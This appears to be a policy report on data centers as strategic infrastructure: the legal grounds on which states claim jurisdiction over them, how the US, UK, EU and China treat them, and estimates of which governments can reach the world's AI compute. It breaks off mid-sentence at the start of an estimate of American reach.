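# Cloud Data Centers as Strategic Infrastructure, and the Jurisdiction That Governs Them

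## Data centers, cloud computing and the grounds on which a state claims authority

A data center is an industrial building that houses many computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. Banks, phone companies, websites and AI companies all depend on data centers. Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together, and answering requests from millions of users takes even more. People in the field call this computing capacity *compute*. A company that needs compute can buy machines or use cloud computing, which means renting time on someone else's machines over a network.

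A state can regulate the data centers on its territory. States also regulate their own companies abroad, and some claim authority over technology that came from their country, so one data center can fall under three or four governments at once. Governments use these claims to decide who may buy chips, to demand stored data and, in extreme cases, to seize a data center or cut it off. Whether they now treat compute as a strategic asset, to be guarded for reasons of national power, or still as an ordinary commercial service depends largely on how they use these claims.

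### The building and the parties to it

The basic unit of a data center is the server, roughly a desktop computer without a screen or keyboard. A server for AI holds several accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic; most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Technicians stack the servers in racks, each with its own power unit and network switch. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) describes the power, cooling and network systems that support the racks. Electricity arrives from the grid at high voltage, and a large site has a substation to convert it. If the grid fails, batteries supply power for a few minutes until diesel generators start. The computers use 70 to 90% of the power, and cooling uses most of the rest. Fibre cables connect the site to the internet.

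When Pilz and Heim wrote, a typical new data center had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough for some 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest AI sites are now far larger. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile of a site in Texas, lists 824 megawatts for the computers alone in 2026, compute equal to about a million H100s, and a cost of $31.2 billion.

No single company has to own and run all this. Robb's (2025) *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reports that at Abilene the developer, Lancium, only finds the land and provides the power infrastructure. According to *OpenAI*, an entry in Baxtel's industry directory, a second company, Crusoe, put up eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, which runs the capacity for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Oracle also owns the chips, according to Epoch AI. The site therefore involves a landowner, an owner of the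 buildings, a chip owner that is also the *operator* (the company that runs the data center or sells cloud services from it), a customer, and the end users who type questions into ChatGPT. Elsewhere, a reseller may rent capacity in bulk from the operator and rent it out to customers under its own name. All four companies at Abilene are American, so foreign law hardly comes up, but at a site abroad each company could come from a different country.

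These parties have very unequal power over what happens inside the machines. Some data centers offer only *colocation*, in which customers bring their own servers and the landlord sells them power, cooling and a network connection. *Fast Networks for High-Performance Distributed Trust* (2025), a computer security paper, distinguishes this from a cloud by who controls the hypervisor, the layer of software that divides one physical server among several customers. A cloud provider controls the hypervisor on every server, while colocation customers keep full control of their software. The colocation landlord does have physical access, and the paper warns that a malicious one could fit hidden hardware inside a customer's server to read its memory. That would be sabotage, whereas a cloud provider can end a rental or copy unencrypted files with its ordinary administrative tools. A government that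 only wants the machines off can go to whoever supplies the electricity, but one that wants data, or wants to know what a customer is training, will usually need the operator.

Renting raw capacity in this way, without taking delivery of any chips, is called *infrastructure as a service* (IaaS). Providers commonly charge an hourly rate for each GPU, plus fees for storage and network use, as *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes.

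A hypothetical data center in Malaysia helps distinguish the parties involved. Its operator is a Malaysian-registered subsidiary of a US cloud company, and its servers use Nvidia chips. A Chinese AI developer rents some of the capacity, and a German manufacturer stores files there. In reality, Malaysia hosts data centers of both Amazon Web Services and China's Alibaba. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, interprets this as a hedge that gives the country an alternative if either superpower threatens to cut off access, but exposes what is on its soil to the law of both.

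### Territory and nationality

A state's legal authority over a matter is its *jurisdiction*, and under international law a state that claims it should have some link to the matter. Many lawyers start from the *Restatement (Fourth)*, the American Law Institute's 2018 summary of US foreign relations law, which requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it wants to regulate. The least disputed basis for that connection is the *territorial principle*, which gives a state authority over people, property and conduct inside its borders. Malaysia can therefore regulate a data center within its borders, including the building, staff, cooling water and use of the chips, whatever the nationality of the companies involved.

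Even territorial claims to jurisdiction can be uncertain. If two foreign companies settle a deal in dollars and the payment clears through an American bank, it is unclear whether the US has a genuine territorial connection to the deal. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, raises this question and regrets that the Restatement's drafters left the term undefined. The same doubt arises with data, since a file sent from Germany to Malaysia can cross the cables of several countries.

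Under the *nationality principle*, a state has authority over its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply this to data centers in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*. A government can use an operator headquartered at home as a "jurisdictional hook" into a data center abroad. Through the operator, it can ask for records, check what AI companies do with their compute, or enforce rules against them. They count a company as an operator if it runs the site or provides cloud services from it, but not if it only lends money or sells hardware.

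*Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) lists the further grounds in the *Restatement*. A state may regulate conduct abroad that has a substantial effect at home, conduct that harms its nationals, and conduct by foreigners directed against its security or other fundamental interests (the *protective principle*). Any state may also punish a few crimes of universal concern, such as piracy and genocide. Criddle argues that this list gives powerful states too much authority, because a law that binds foreigners abroad subjects a people to rules it never accepted and so violates its right to self-determination. On this view, laws for a state's own citizens abroad do not violate that right, as long as those citizens keep their political rights. In the Malaysian case, the objection would apply if a US order to the cloud company determined what happens to a German company's files. Criddle grants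 that few international lawyers dispute the wider view of state authority, so this is a minority reading of the law.

### Subsidiaries, chips and the pipeline dispute of 1982

Nationality is usually easy to determine for a person but hard for a company with a parent in one country and a subsidiary in another. The classic dispute over this predates cloud computing by decades. In June 1982 the Reagan administration, which was trying to obstruct a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe, extended a ban on American pipeline equipment to the foreign subsidiaries of US firms and to foreign firms that merely produced such equipment under American licences. The European Community (1982), forerunner of the EU, protested that August that both extensions were unlawful.

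The Community argued that a company takes its nationality from its place of incorporation and registered office, so having an American parent does not make a European subsidiary American. It relied on the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Barcelona Traction*, while conceding that the case had concerned the narrower question of a state's right to take up a company's grievance against another state. The US rules instead determined nationality by ownership and control. Under the Community's test, the operator of the Malaysian data center is a Malaysian company, and the United States can claim jurisdiction based on nationality only over its parent.

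That helps Malaysia less than it seems to. The parent is American under any test, and the US can order it to use its control over the subsidiary. If administrators at headquarters can open the German files remotely, the subsidiary's registered office protects very little. An order to the parent is much less effective when the subsidiary has its own staff and keys and headquarters cannot open the files. Richardson and colleagues go by the location of headquarters, which is a fair guide to where a government will apply pressure but does not settle the legal question.

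The other half of the ban rested on a stranger idea, that a state keeps authority over its goods and technology after they leave the country. The European Community replied that "goods and technology do not have any nationality" and that it knew of no rule of international law that gave a state such authority abroad. The US never gave the idea up. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, states in *Foreign Direct Product Rules* that its regulations may still cover American items overseas, as well as items that foreigners make overseas with American components or technology. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) describes how Nvidia designs AI chips in the US and the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. If technology conferred nationality,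 the chip in the Malaysian rack would be American, Taiwanese and Dutch.

Lawyers still disagree about this claim. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, a 2023 post on a site for specialists in conflicts between legal systems, lists the application of these rules to foreign companies abroad among three US practices that appear to violate customary international law. Defenders cite the protective principle, under which a state may act against threats to its security wherever they arise. The US lacked that defense in 1982 because it had based the pipeline rules on foreign policy and not on national security, as the Community pointed out. It does invoke national security for its chip controls. The main question is whether a sale between two foreign companies can count as conduct "directed against" American security. The argument that it can seems stronger for a cluster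 that could train military models than for ordinary office equipment, and international courts have mostly been reluctant to second-guess a state about its own security.

### From a claim to control

The *Restatement*, in Ryngaert's summary, divides jurisdiction into authority to make law (to prescribe), to apply it through courts and tribunals (to adjudicate) and to compel compliance (to enforce), with different limits on each. A state's authority to prescribe can extend worldwide, but its authority to enforce generally stops at its border, because its police may not act on another state's soil without that state's consent. The US can therefore write rules for the Malaysian data center, but it cannot send marshals to shut down a server there unless Malaysia consents.

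A government that wants obedience abroad therefore puts pressure on whatever it can reach at home. In October, the Congressional Research Service (1982) recorded that French, British, Italian and German companies had defied the pipeline ban and that Washington had responded by barring exports of American oil and gas equipment and technology to them. This made defiance expensive but could not force the companies to comply. The American claim over technology still draws much of its force from the power to withhold exports. A company that expects to need the next generation of chips has a reason to respect the seller's government, even if its lawyers reject the legal theory. A US cloud company is even more exposed, because American courts can reach its headquarters, its executives and much of its money.

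Two governments can also give the operator contradictory orders, and international law offers it little help. The 1987 *Restatement* held that a state must not exercise even a well-founded claim where doing so would be unreasonable, which meant weighing other states' interests against its own. The 2018 version reduced this to a principle for interpreting American statutes. Ryngaert agrees that too few states follow the older rule for it to count as customary law, but argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality still impose some restraint. Where a federal statute plainly conflicts with international law, American judges apply the statute.

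In such a conflict, whether a state's claim becomes control depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements, according to Richardson and colleagues. Lehdonvirta and colleagues expect states with compute on their territory to be better placed to impose rules on it, because enforcement from abroad is difficult and other states contest it. Malaysia, for example, can send inspectors to a data center on its territory or order the power company to disconnect it. But Malaysia does not run the hypervisor, and if its police seized the disks, they might find only encrypted data that they could not read without the key. Huynh, drawing on the political scientist Stephen Krasner, gives an older example of legal authority without full control. The Ottoman sultans of the nineteenth century were sovereign in law over all their lands, yet foreign lenders managed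 the income from customs duties.

Which ground a government relies on also depends on which of its offices is acting.

| Kind of agency | Usual ground | Its hold on the Malaysian data center |
|---|---|---|
| Export licensing office, such as BIS | Territory when goods leave the country; after that, origin of the technology | The Nvidia chips |
| Prosecutors | Nationality of the provider, or its presence in the country | The US parent, for files within its control |
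| Intelligence services | Nationality of the company that must cooperate | The US parent for American services; the Chinese developer for China's |
| Infrastructure regulators | Territory | Power supply, safety and reliability of the site |
| Host government | Territory | The land, the building and the people who work there |

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments that worry about these claims often say they want "compute sovereignty", but they mean different things by it. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides the term into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centers, and the nationality of the vendors that make the accelerators in them. The paper examines nine leading public cloud providers, which together hold about 70% of the world market, and finds that whether a country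 has compute sovereignty depends on the level considered.

The levels are useful here because they correspond closely to the three legal claims. The hypothetical data center gives Malaysia compute at the level of territory, while the provider and the chip vendor are both American. If a Malaysian company bought the operator, the provider level would become Malaysian and the US would lose its claim through the parent company, but it would keep its claim over the chips. If the operator stayed American but Chinese chips replaced Nvidia's, the US would lose its claim over the chips and keep the one through the parent company.

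The levels do not fit perfectly. The second is based on ownership, but at Abilene the land, the buildings and the chips each belong to a different company. For most legal purposes, the operator matters more than any landlord. The levels also leave out customers, although the Chinese developer's and the German manufacturer's own governments can forbid them to use the site without having any authority over the building.

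In the Carnegie India podcast *Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* (Ranjan and Hawkins 2025), Hawkins calls it misleading to treat sovereignty as something a country either has or lacks. The kind of control a government needs depends on the risk it is worried about. If a supplier might stop selling it chips, a domestic data center full of imported accelerators helps only until those chips become outdated. If a foreign court might order a provider to disclose files, the government needs a provider outside that court's reach. And if it wants to be able to inspect or close a data center, it needs the site on its own soil and must find the electricity, water and land to support it.

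## Whether governments treat data centers as strategic infrastructure

Politicians in many countries now describe data centers as vital to national power. They can say this without acting on it, so a better guide is what governments do to data centers that they do not do to warehouses or car plants. *Strategic infrastructure* here means facilities that a state protects, promotes, restricts or commands for the sake of national power and not only for commerce. Five kinds of government action help identify it.

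| Test | Ordinary commercial treatment | Strategic treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Legal designation | General business and building law | A special category with its own duties and government help |
| Power and land | The same queue as other customers | A place near the front, or land that others cannot get |
| Public money | Tax breaks open to any large investor | Funds justified by defense or by independence from foreigners |
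| Foreign owners and suppliers | Anyone may buy the company or sell it equipment | The government can block a buyer or a vendor |
| Customers | The operator serves anyone who pays | The government decides which foreigners may rent capacity |

Governments have always offered cheap land and tax breaks to employers they want, so a subsidized data center may be no more strategic than a subsidized car plant. Turning away a foreign buyer or a paying customer is stronger evidence of strategic treatment, because it costs the country money and the government probably has more than commerce in mind. An official designation is hard to judge by its name alone, because the legal effects vary so much between countries.

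### The United States: no designation and a shorter technology list

American law defines *critical infrastructure* as systems and assets so vital that their loss would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety. Presidents decide by memorandum which industries belong, and the current one, from April 2024, lists 16 sectors, including energy, water and information technology, each with a lead agency. Data centers have no sector of their own. The think tank report *Securing the Stack* (American Security Project, 2026) explains that they fall under several sectors with different lead agencies, and that no agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data center. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the whole system, which the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes as a set of voluntary partnerships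 with companies.

The White House's *Presidential Message on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience Month* (2025) praised the rapid development of AI data centers, but the number of critical infrastructure sectors stayed at 16. In September 2026, the administration was still debating a critical infrastructure designation for AI. *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) reported in November that industry groups had spent months pushing for one.

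The White House appeared to downgrade data centers in August 2026, when it revised its list of "critical and emerging technologies" for the first time since 2024 and cut it from 18 areas to 14. CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* lists data centers and advanced cloud services among the items removed, along with batteries and gas turbine engines.

The list has a fairly narrow purpose. It appears in an appendix to the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), which directs federal agencies to include a dedicated focus on American leadership in the listed areas in their research and development. It gives companies no permits and imposes no duties on them. TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage* says the strategy also underpins export policy, but describes the change as more a refocusing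 than a demotion. Much of what goes into an AI data center is still on the list, including supercomputing for AI, specialized AI hardware, and data storage.

The same strategy calls for agencies to put research money where it complements private investment, and to rely more on companies as a technology approaches commercial use. The American Security Project estimates that more than $500 billion has gone into new AI data centers, so a federal research agency has little reason to make them a priority. The deletion probably reflects a view that data centers no longer need federal research, which makes it weak evidence that the White House sees them as ordinary businesses.

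### Electricity and the Defense Production Act

Electricity is the main shortage facing new data centers, and the administration has invoked national defense in its electricity policy. On April 20, 2026, President Trump signed five determinations under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for steering industry toward defense needs. They cover grid equipment, large-scale energy projects, coal, natural gas and petroleum.

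The act's best-known power, in Title I, lets the government make companies fill some orders before others. The April determinations instead use section 303, in Title III, which covers financial support for production. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*, the president must first formally find that the product is essential to national defense, that American industry cannot supply it in time without help, and that federal support is the most cost-effective way to get it. The president then hands the authority to an agency, which may buy the product, commit to buying it later, or pay for new production capacity. Pillsbury, a law firm, includes grants and loans among the options.

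The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-10* (2026) makes these findings for transformers, transmission lines, substations, circuit breakers, and the materials and tools used to make them. It also waives the section's usual requirements, citing the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025, and directs the Energy Secretary to make the purchases and commitments. The White House's *Presidential Determination No. 2026-09* (2026) is a similar determination for large-scale energy infrastructure. *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026) reports that this determination found that financing risks, regulatory delays and market barriers were holding such projects back.

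The grid determination does not mention data centers, and section 303 cannot be used to move a data center ahead of other customers waiting for power. However, Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that the coal determination does link coal plants to the energy demands of AI, among other needs. ENR, an engineering magazine, found no projects, funding amounts or award dates in the determinations. The Federation of American Scientists could not identify a clear source of money either, but pointed to whatever remains of $1 billion that Congress had already provided and to a Pentagon request for $30.4 billion for fiscal 2027, nearly 100 times the previous year's amount.

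Sofi's account of PJM, the power market for 13 states and Washington, D.C., suggests that all this does not amount to treating data centers as strategic infrastructure. Planned data centers there would need 48.5 gigawatts, about 30% of the region's peak demand in the summer of 2025. The region also has 55% of US titanium capacity and half of US aluminum capacity, and its factories would need much more electricity in a major war. A defense planner would therefore see the grid as the strategic asset, and data centers as commercial customers competing with arms suppliers for its power.

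States can turn data centers away even if Washington calls the grid a defense matter. Less than three months after the April determinations, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind, so that residents would not pay for power lines built for demand that might never arrive. That concern has some basis. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centers added about $6.5 billion to the $16.4 billion total of one auction for future power supply, mostly because of forecast demand. The estimate holds the supply of power largely fixed, so data centers are not the only cause of the high price. In March the big technology companies had promised the White House that they would pay the full cost of the infrastructure they need. But federal regulators oversee wholesale power and states oversee most retail rates, so no one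 has authority over the whole agreement.

### Federal land, foreign money and foreign customers

The federal government faces fewer constraints on land it owns. In July 2025 Trump ordered the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to authorize data centers on suitable federal sites. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) summarizes the order, which also offers faster permits under FAST-41, a program that coordinates reviews by different agencies. The order covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts, according to Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Commerce Department is also to offer financial support, which could include loans, loan guarantees or grants, according to PolicyRisk's *President Orders Fast-Pass for AI Data Centers on Uncle Sam's Land* (2025).

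Federal land records show 35 proposals related to data centers, including 17 for campuses and 13 for broader AI infrastructure, according to DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say*. These proposals are weak evidence that the government treats data centers as strategic infrastructure, because they may not be built and because oil companies and ranchers also lease federal land. The use of military land is somewhat stronger evidence, although the armed forces have also leased sites to solar developers.

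The US treats data centers most clearly as strategic when foreigners want to own or use them. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, describes the checks. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States may review a foreign investor's stake, even a minority one, and some purchases of land near military installations. A Justice Department program restricts vendor, employment and investment arrangements that would give certain countries access to sensitive data about Americans. WilmerHale also advises operators to check who their tenants and cloud customers are and what they will do with the chips, because of export controls. Since November 2026 those controls have included a rule on remote access to advanced chips. The committee may also review a warehouse company's purchase of land near a military installation, but the company does not have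 to check what its tenants are computing.

The US government is less strict about equipment and staff. The American Security Project reports that American companies still buy circuit boards, optical components and liquid cooling equipment from Chinese manufacturers. Federal agencies' systems on commercial clouds must meet physical security rules meant to deter insiders, but no general federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers.

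### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In September 2024 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, designated data centers critical national infrastructure, a step Washington is debating. They were the first new category since space and defense in 2015. The designation was an administrative decision that needed no act of Parliament and placed no new legal duties on operators. It gave the industry a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre, and coordinated help from the emergency services in an incident.

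The duties come from separate legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. As introduced, the bill extends Britain's 2018 network security regulations to data centers of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. Operators must manage security risks, give first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72. The worst breaches can bring fines of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bill also lets ministers direct operators where national security requires it. The 1-megawatt threshold is far below the roughly 20 megawatts of Pilz and Heim's typical new site, so the bill covers ordinary hosting companies as well as AI clusters, and its main purpose seems to be keeping services running.

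Other British measures are closer to industrial policy. Ministers have let developers of large data centers opt into the national planning system that handles power stations and airports, which takes the decision away from the local council. Buyers must also notify the government before taking control of certain data infrastructure companies that serve public bodies. Apart from sanctions, Britain has no general rule on which foreigners an operator may serve.

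The EU took a different route, designating data centers through its main cybersecurity law, NIS2. The law places data center and cloud providers in a sector of high criticality called digital infrastructure and requires them to manage risk and report incidents. It also covers hospitals and railways, and in a lighter form postal services and food manufacturers, so it hardly singles out compute. The EU's 2019 regulation on screening foreign investment named data processing and storage among the factors member states may consider, but left the decision to each state.

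The European Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026. The act aims to triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's site. Member states would have to make it easier to create "acceleration zones", areas with enough power for new sites. The act would also fund research and grade the cloud services used by public bodies on their independence from foreign control. In 2025 the Commission had already announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large data centers for training models.

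The target of tripling data center capacity is part of a draft law that Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on, and it leaves open who would build the new capacity. American companies could supply most of it, which would give Europe more capacity on its own territory without reducing its dependence on foreign providers. The Commission's rules for public buyers address that dependence more directly than the target does.

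### China's national computing network

China goes furthest in deciding where compute should be. Its demand is concentrated in the big coastal cities, while land and renewable power are cheaper inland. In February 2022, the state planning agency and three other departments finished approving eight national computing hubs and ten data center clusters under a program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". Work that needs an instant response is supposed to stay near its users, while storage, model training and other less urgent work can move to inland regions such as Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

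A government plan of December 2023 described a national computing network in which fast connections would link the hubs, so that customers could draw on distant capacity somewhat as they draw electricity from a grid. Under the plan's targets for the end of 2025, the hubs would receive more than 60% of the country's new computing capacity, and new data centers in them would get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Companies such as Alibaba and the state-owned telecom carriers still build data centers and sell the service, but within the state's plan. The plan has not always matched demand. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025 that many of China's new AI data centers were unused.

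The Chinese government has also steered data centers toward Chinese chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that it had told data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel their orders, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The *Financial Times* reported the same month that some local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips. Those chips needed more power than Nvidia's for the same work, so China was paying extra to depend less on an American supplier. These policies are better evidence that China treats data centers as strategic than the hubs are, since a country might plan hubs simply to save on electricity.

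Foreign cloud companies have long needed Chinese partners, and local companies operate the Chinese versions of Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. But in 2024 the government began a pilot that allows full foreign ownership of data center businesses in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen.

### Whether the United States should designate AI

*The Invisible Backbone* (August 2026), by the AI policy advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the president should make AI the next critical infrastructure sector. It applies a framework that CISA proposed in 2021, which has four criteria: the candidate must be a recognizable group of assets with a common function, its disruption must do debilitating harm, existing rules must fail to manage the risks, and the sector must stand to gain from coordination with government.

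On harm, the group points to the use of AI in military targeting, bank fraud detection and power grid management. A handful of companies build the models behind all these uses, so a flaw in one model could spread widely. Each company can protect only its own systems. A designation would give AI a lead agency, which would coordinate security standards and identify the most important companies. Intelligence agencies would prepare threat estimates, and companies would have to report cyber incidents. Operators would also get help, often free, such as incident response and threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. The group separately asks Congress for a power to set binding security baselines, which suggests that designation alone would not provide it.

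In 2024 the White House declined to make space systems a critical infrastructure sector, and officials explained that space was already so much a part of other sectors that a separate one made no sense. This precedent is the hardest problem for Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal to add a sector for AI, because the same could be said of AI, which the group itself describes as part of nearly everything. The group answers that space already had regulators, whereas no agency has comparable authority over AI, and that AI faces threats without parallel elsewhere, such as poisoned training data and stolen models. That may be a fair case for protecting models, but it is a poor reason to designate data centers as critical infrastructure. The American Security Project's narrower proposal, a seventeenth sector for AI data centers alone, is based on physical dangers such as power failures,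 sabotage, and attacks like the Iranian drone strikes on Amazon sites in the Gulf in March 2026.

Cost is the simplest objection. The American Security Project estimates that cyber and physical defenses will need an extra $2 billion by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion for additional compute. The expense would be negligible for the largest operators but might matter to smaller ones, because much of the cost of audits and reporting is the same whatever the size of the company. A designation could therefore favor incumbents. The think tank argues that today's overlapping rules already slow construction and concentrate the market, and that a single federal framework would help. It would help if it replaced the existing rules, but a presidential memorandum cannot repeal state law, so without action by Congress the new duties would mostly be added to the old ones.

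It is also unclear who would be in charge. Americans for Responsible Innovation favors CISA, which has experience with eight sectors. But the agency has lost roughly a third of its staff since the beginning of 2025, though it plans to hire more than 300 people (Axios, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). It was also missing from the White House's AI task force, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026). The Commerce and Treasury departments have had more influence on AI policy under Trump. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, predicted to CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency would start a turf war.

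Other critics, such as the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, complain that nearly anything can count as critical infrastructure under current policy. The advocacy group's definition of the AI sector gives that complaint some support because it includes chip factories, delivery platforms and even power plants on data center sites. Boguslaw's sources fear that companies and police would use the new channels mainly to exchange information about people who oppose AI. Some of the threats are real. The American Security Project reports that protesters have thrown homemade explosives at data center equipment, which justifies sharing information about attacks but not about critics.

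One objection is that compute is a replaceable service. Unlike a city that depends on a dam, a cloud customer can often move its work to another data center, and a company training a model can usually wait. But moving requires spare capacity, and there is little of it. The American Security Project says demand exceeds supply and that about 60% of the capacity planned for 2027 was at a standstill in May 2026. Extra data centers also would not help with some failures, such as a fault in software that a provider runs at all its sites. And a hospital that relies on one provider's model cannot easily switch to another during an emergency. Replaceability is therefore a good argument against designating every data center, but a much weaker one against protecting the few services that many others depend on.

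CISA seems to be moving toward that kind of selection. Its acting director wants to focus on "crown jewels", the systems whose loss would do the most damage, rather than on broad sectors, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. A program called ANCHOR-CI, which began in July 2026, also lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors, Hayden told CyberScoop. A large data center operator could therefore become critical infrastructure as a member of the information technology sector, without the president deciding what to do about AI as a whole.

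## How much of the world's computing capacity each government can reach

Governments call AI compute a strategic asset but don't systematically track where it is, according to the OECD paper *The geography of AI compute*. Cloud companies keep the number of chips at each site secret, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as customs records, satellite images, press reports and lists of the chips that providers offer customers. Researchers also need to count different things depending on the basis for a government's legal claim. They count buildings if the claim is based on territory, operators if it is based on nationality, and chip designers if it is based on technology.

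### Where the chips are

The United States has far more AI compute on its territory than any other country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a page of research summaries, gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, with the remaining 18% or so spread across all other countries. An Epoch AI estimate from May 2025 gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%, but it measured the performance of GPU clusters rather than trade, so the two estimates do not show that China's share has fallen.

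Customs records are an especially weak guide to China's computing capacity. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the compute in the country.

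Individual sites differ just as much. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had 7% as much AI compute as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site at about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with 170 megawatts of power for the computers. The analysts estimated when each building opened by looking for signs in satellite images that the cooling fans were turning. They combined this evidence with company disclosures and data on Huawei's chips.

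Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts. (The largest site by power is now New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts.) Horinger therefore has 18% of Colossus 2's power but only 7% of its compute, so Huawei's chips do about 40% as much work per megawatt as Colossus 2's. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and an error of that size would be far too small to explain the gap.

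China may have bigger sites. In August 2026, Tom's Hardware relayed a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed source, that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data center using only Chinese chips and had switched on part of it. If those chips are no more efficient than Horinger's, the whole site would provide about 480,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Colossus 2. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is hidden from outsiders.

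Most of the world's AI compute is probably in the United States, even with generous allowances for hidden Chinese capacity. The US government can regulate that compute without relying on a disputed theory of jurisdiction. The arguments over subsidiaries and the nationality of technology matter for compute in other countries.

### Who operates data centers outside the United States

The most detailed evidence on foreign operators comes from Richardson and colleagues, who assembled a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States. In the second and third quarters of 2024, they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centers, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. If nothing clear came up, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They checked every entry themselves rather than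 relying on the AI-generated summaries alone. The projects, some built and some only planned, are in 123 countries and represent $360 billion of investment.

The wording of the question probably influenced the findings. A search for sovereign projects and partnerships with large companies should find a government's deal with Microsoft more easily than a local hosting firm's new building.

To identify operators, the researchers started with a list of well-known companies: ten American, twelve Chinese and four from elsewhere. They counted these as operators by default, then checked each case by hand. The American list includes Equinix, whose main business is colocation. Equinix counts as much as Amazon in the results, although it has far less power over its customers' machines.

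A simple count of projects would give a ministry's server room the same weight as a campus for training AI models. Few projects disclosed how many chips they had, so Richardson and colleagues used reported investment as a proxy for compute. Weighting by value changes the results a great deal:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
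| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but these tend to be the expensive ones. Chinese companies' projects outside China make up only about 1% of the total value, so in this dataset Beijing has little reach abroad through its operators, and that reach is concentrated in a few countries. In eight countries, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh, all the investment with a known American or Chinese operator was Chinese. In 26 others it was all American, and in Namibia it was evenly split.

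The paper also states that foreign companies operate about 53% of the value. That figure seems to be the sum of the American 48% and the Chinese 5%, but most of the Chinese share is in China, where those companies are not foreign. About 49% would be closer.

Investment is a rough proxy for computing capacity because construction costs vary between countries, large buyers get discounts, and a dollar spent on ordinary storage buys much less AI compute than a dollar spent on GPUs. The figures for AI projects partly avoid the last problem, but they depend on whether a press report mentioned AI.

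A bigger gap is that the researchers could not identify the operator for 53% of projects, partly because planned data centers often haven't announced one. Some of those planned centers may never open. Of all projects, 12% had reported delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks, and in Malaysia the figure was 30%. Where the operator is known, American companies account for about 75% of the value. The data also stop in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the current building boom. Horinger's first building, for example, started operating in June 2025.

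### An estimate of American reach

Richardson and colleagues use their results to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over. They take 54% as the share on American soil, a figure from the market analysts Synergy Research Group, and add the American-operated share of the rest:

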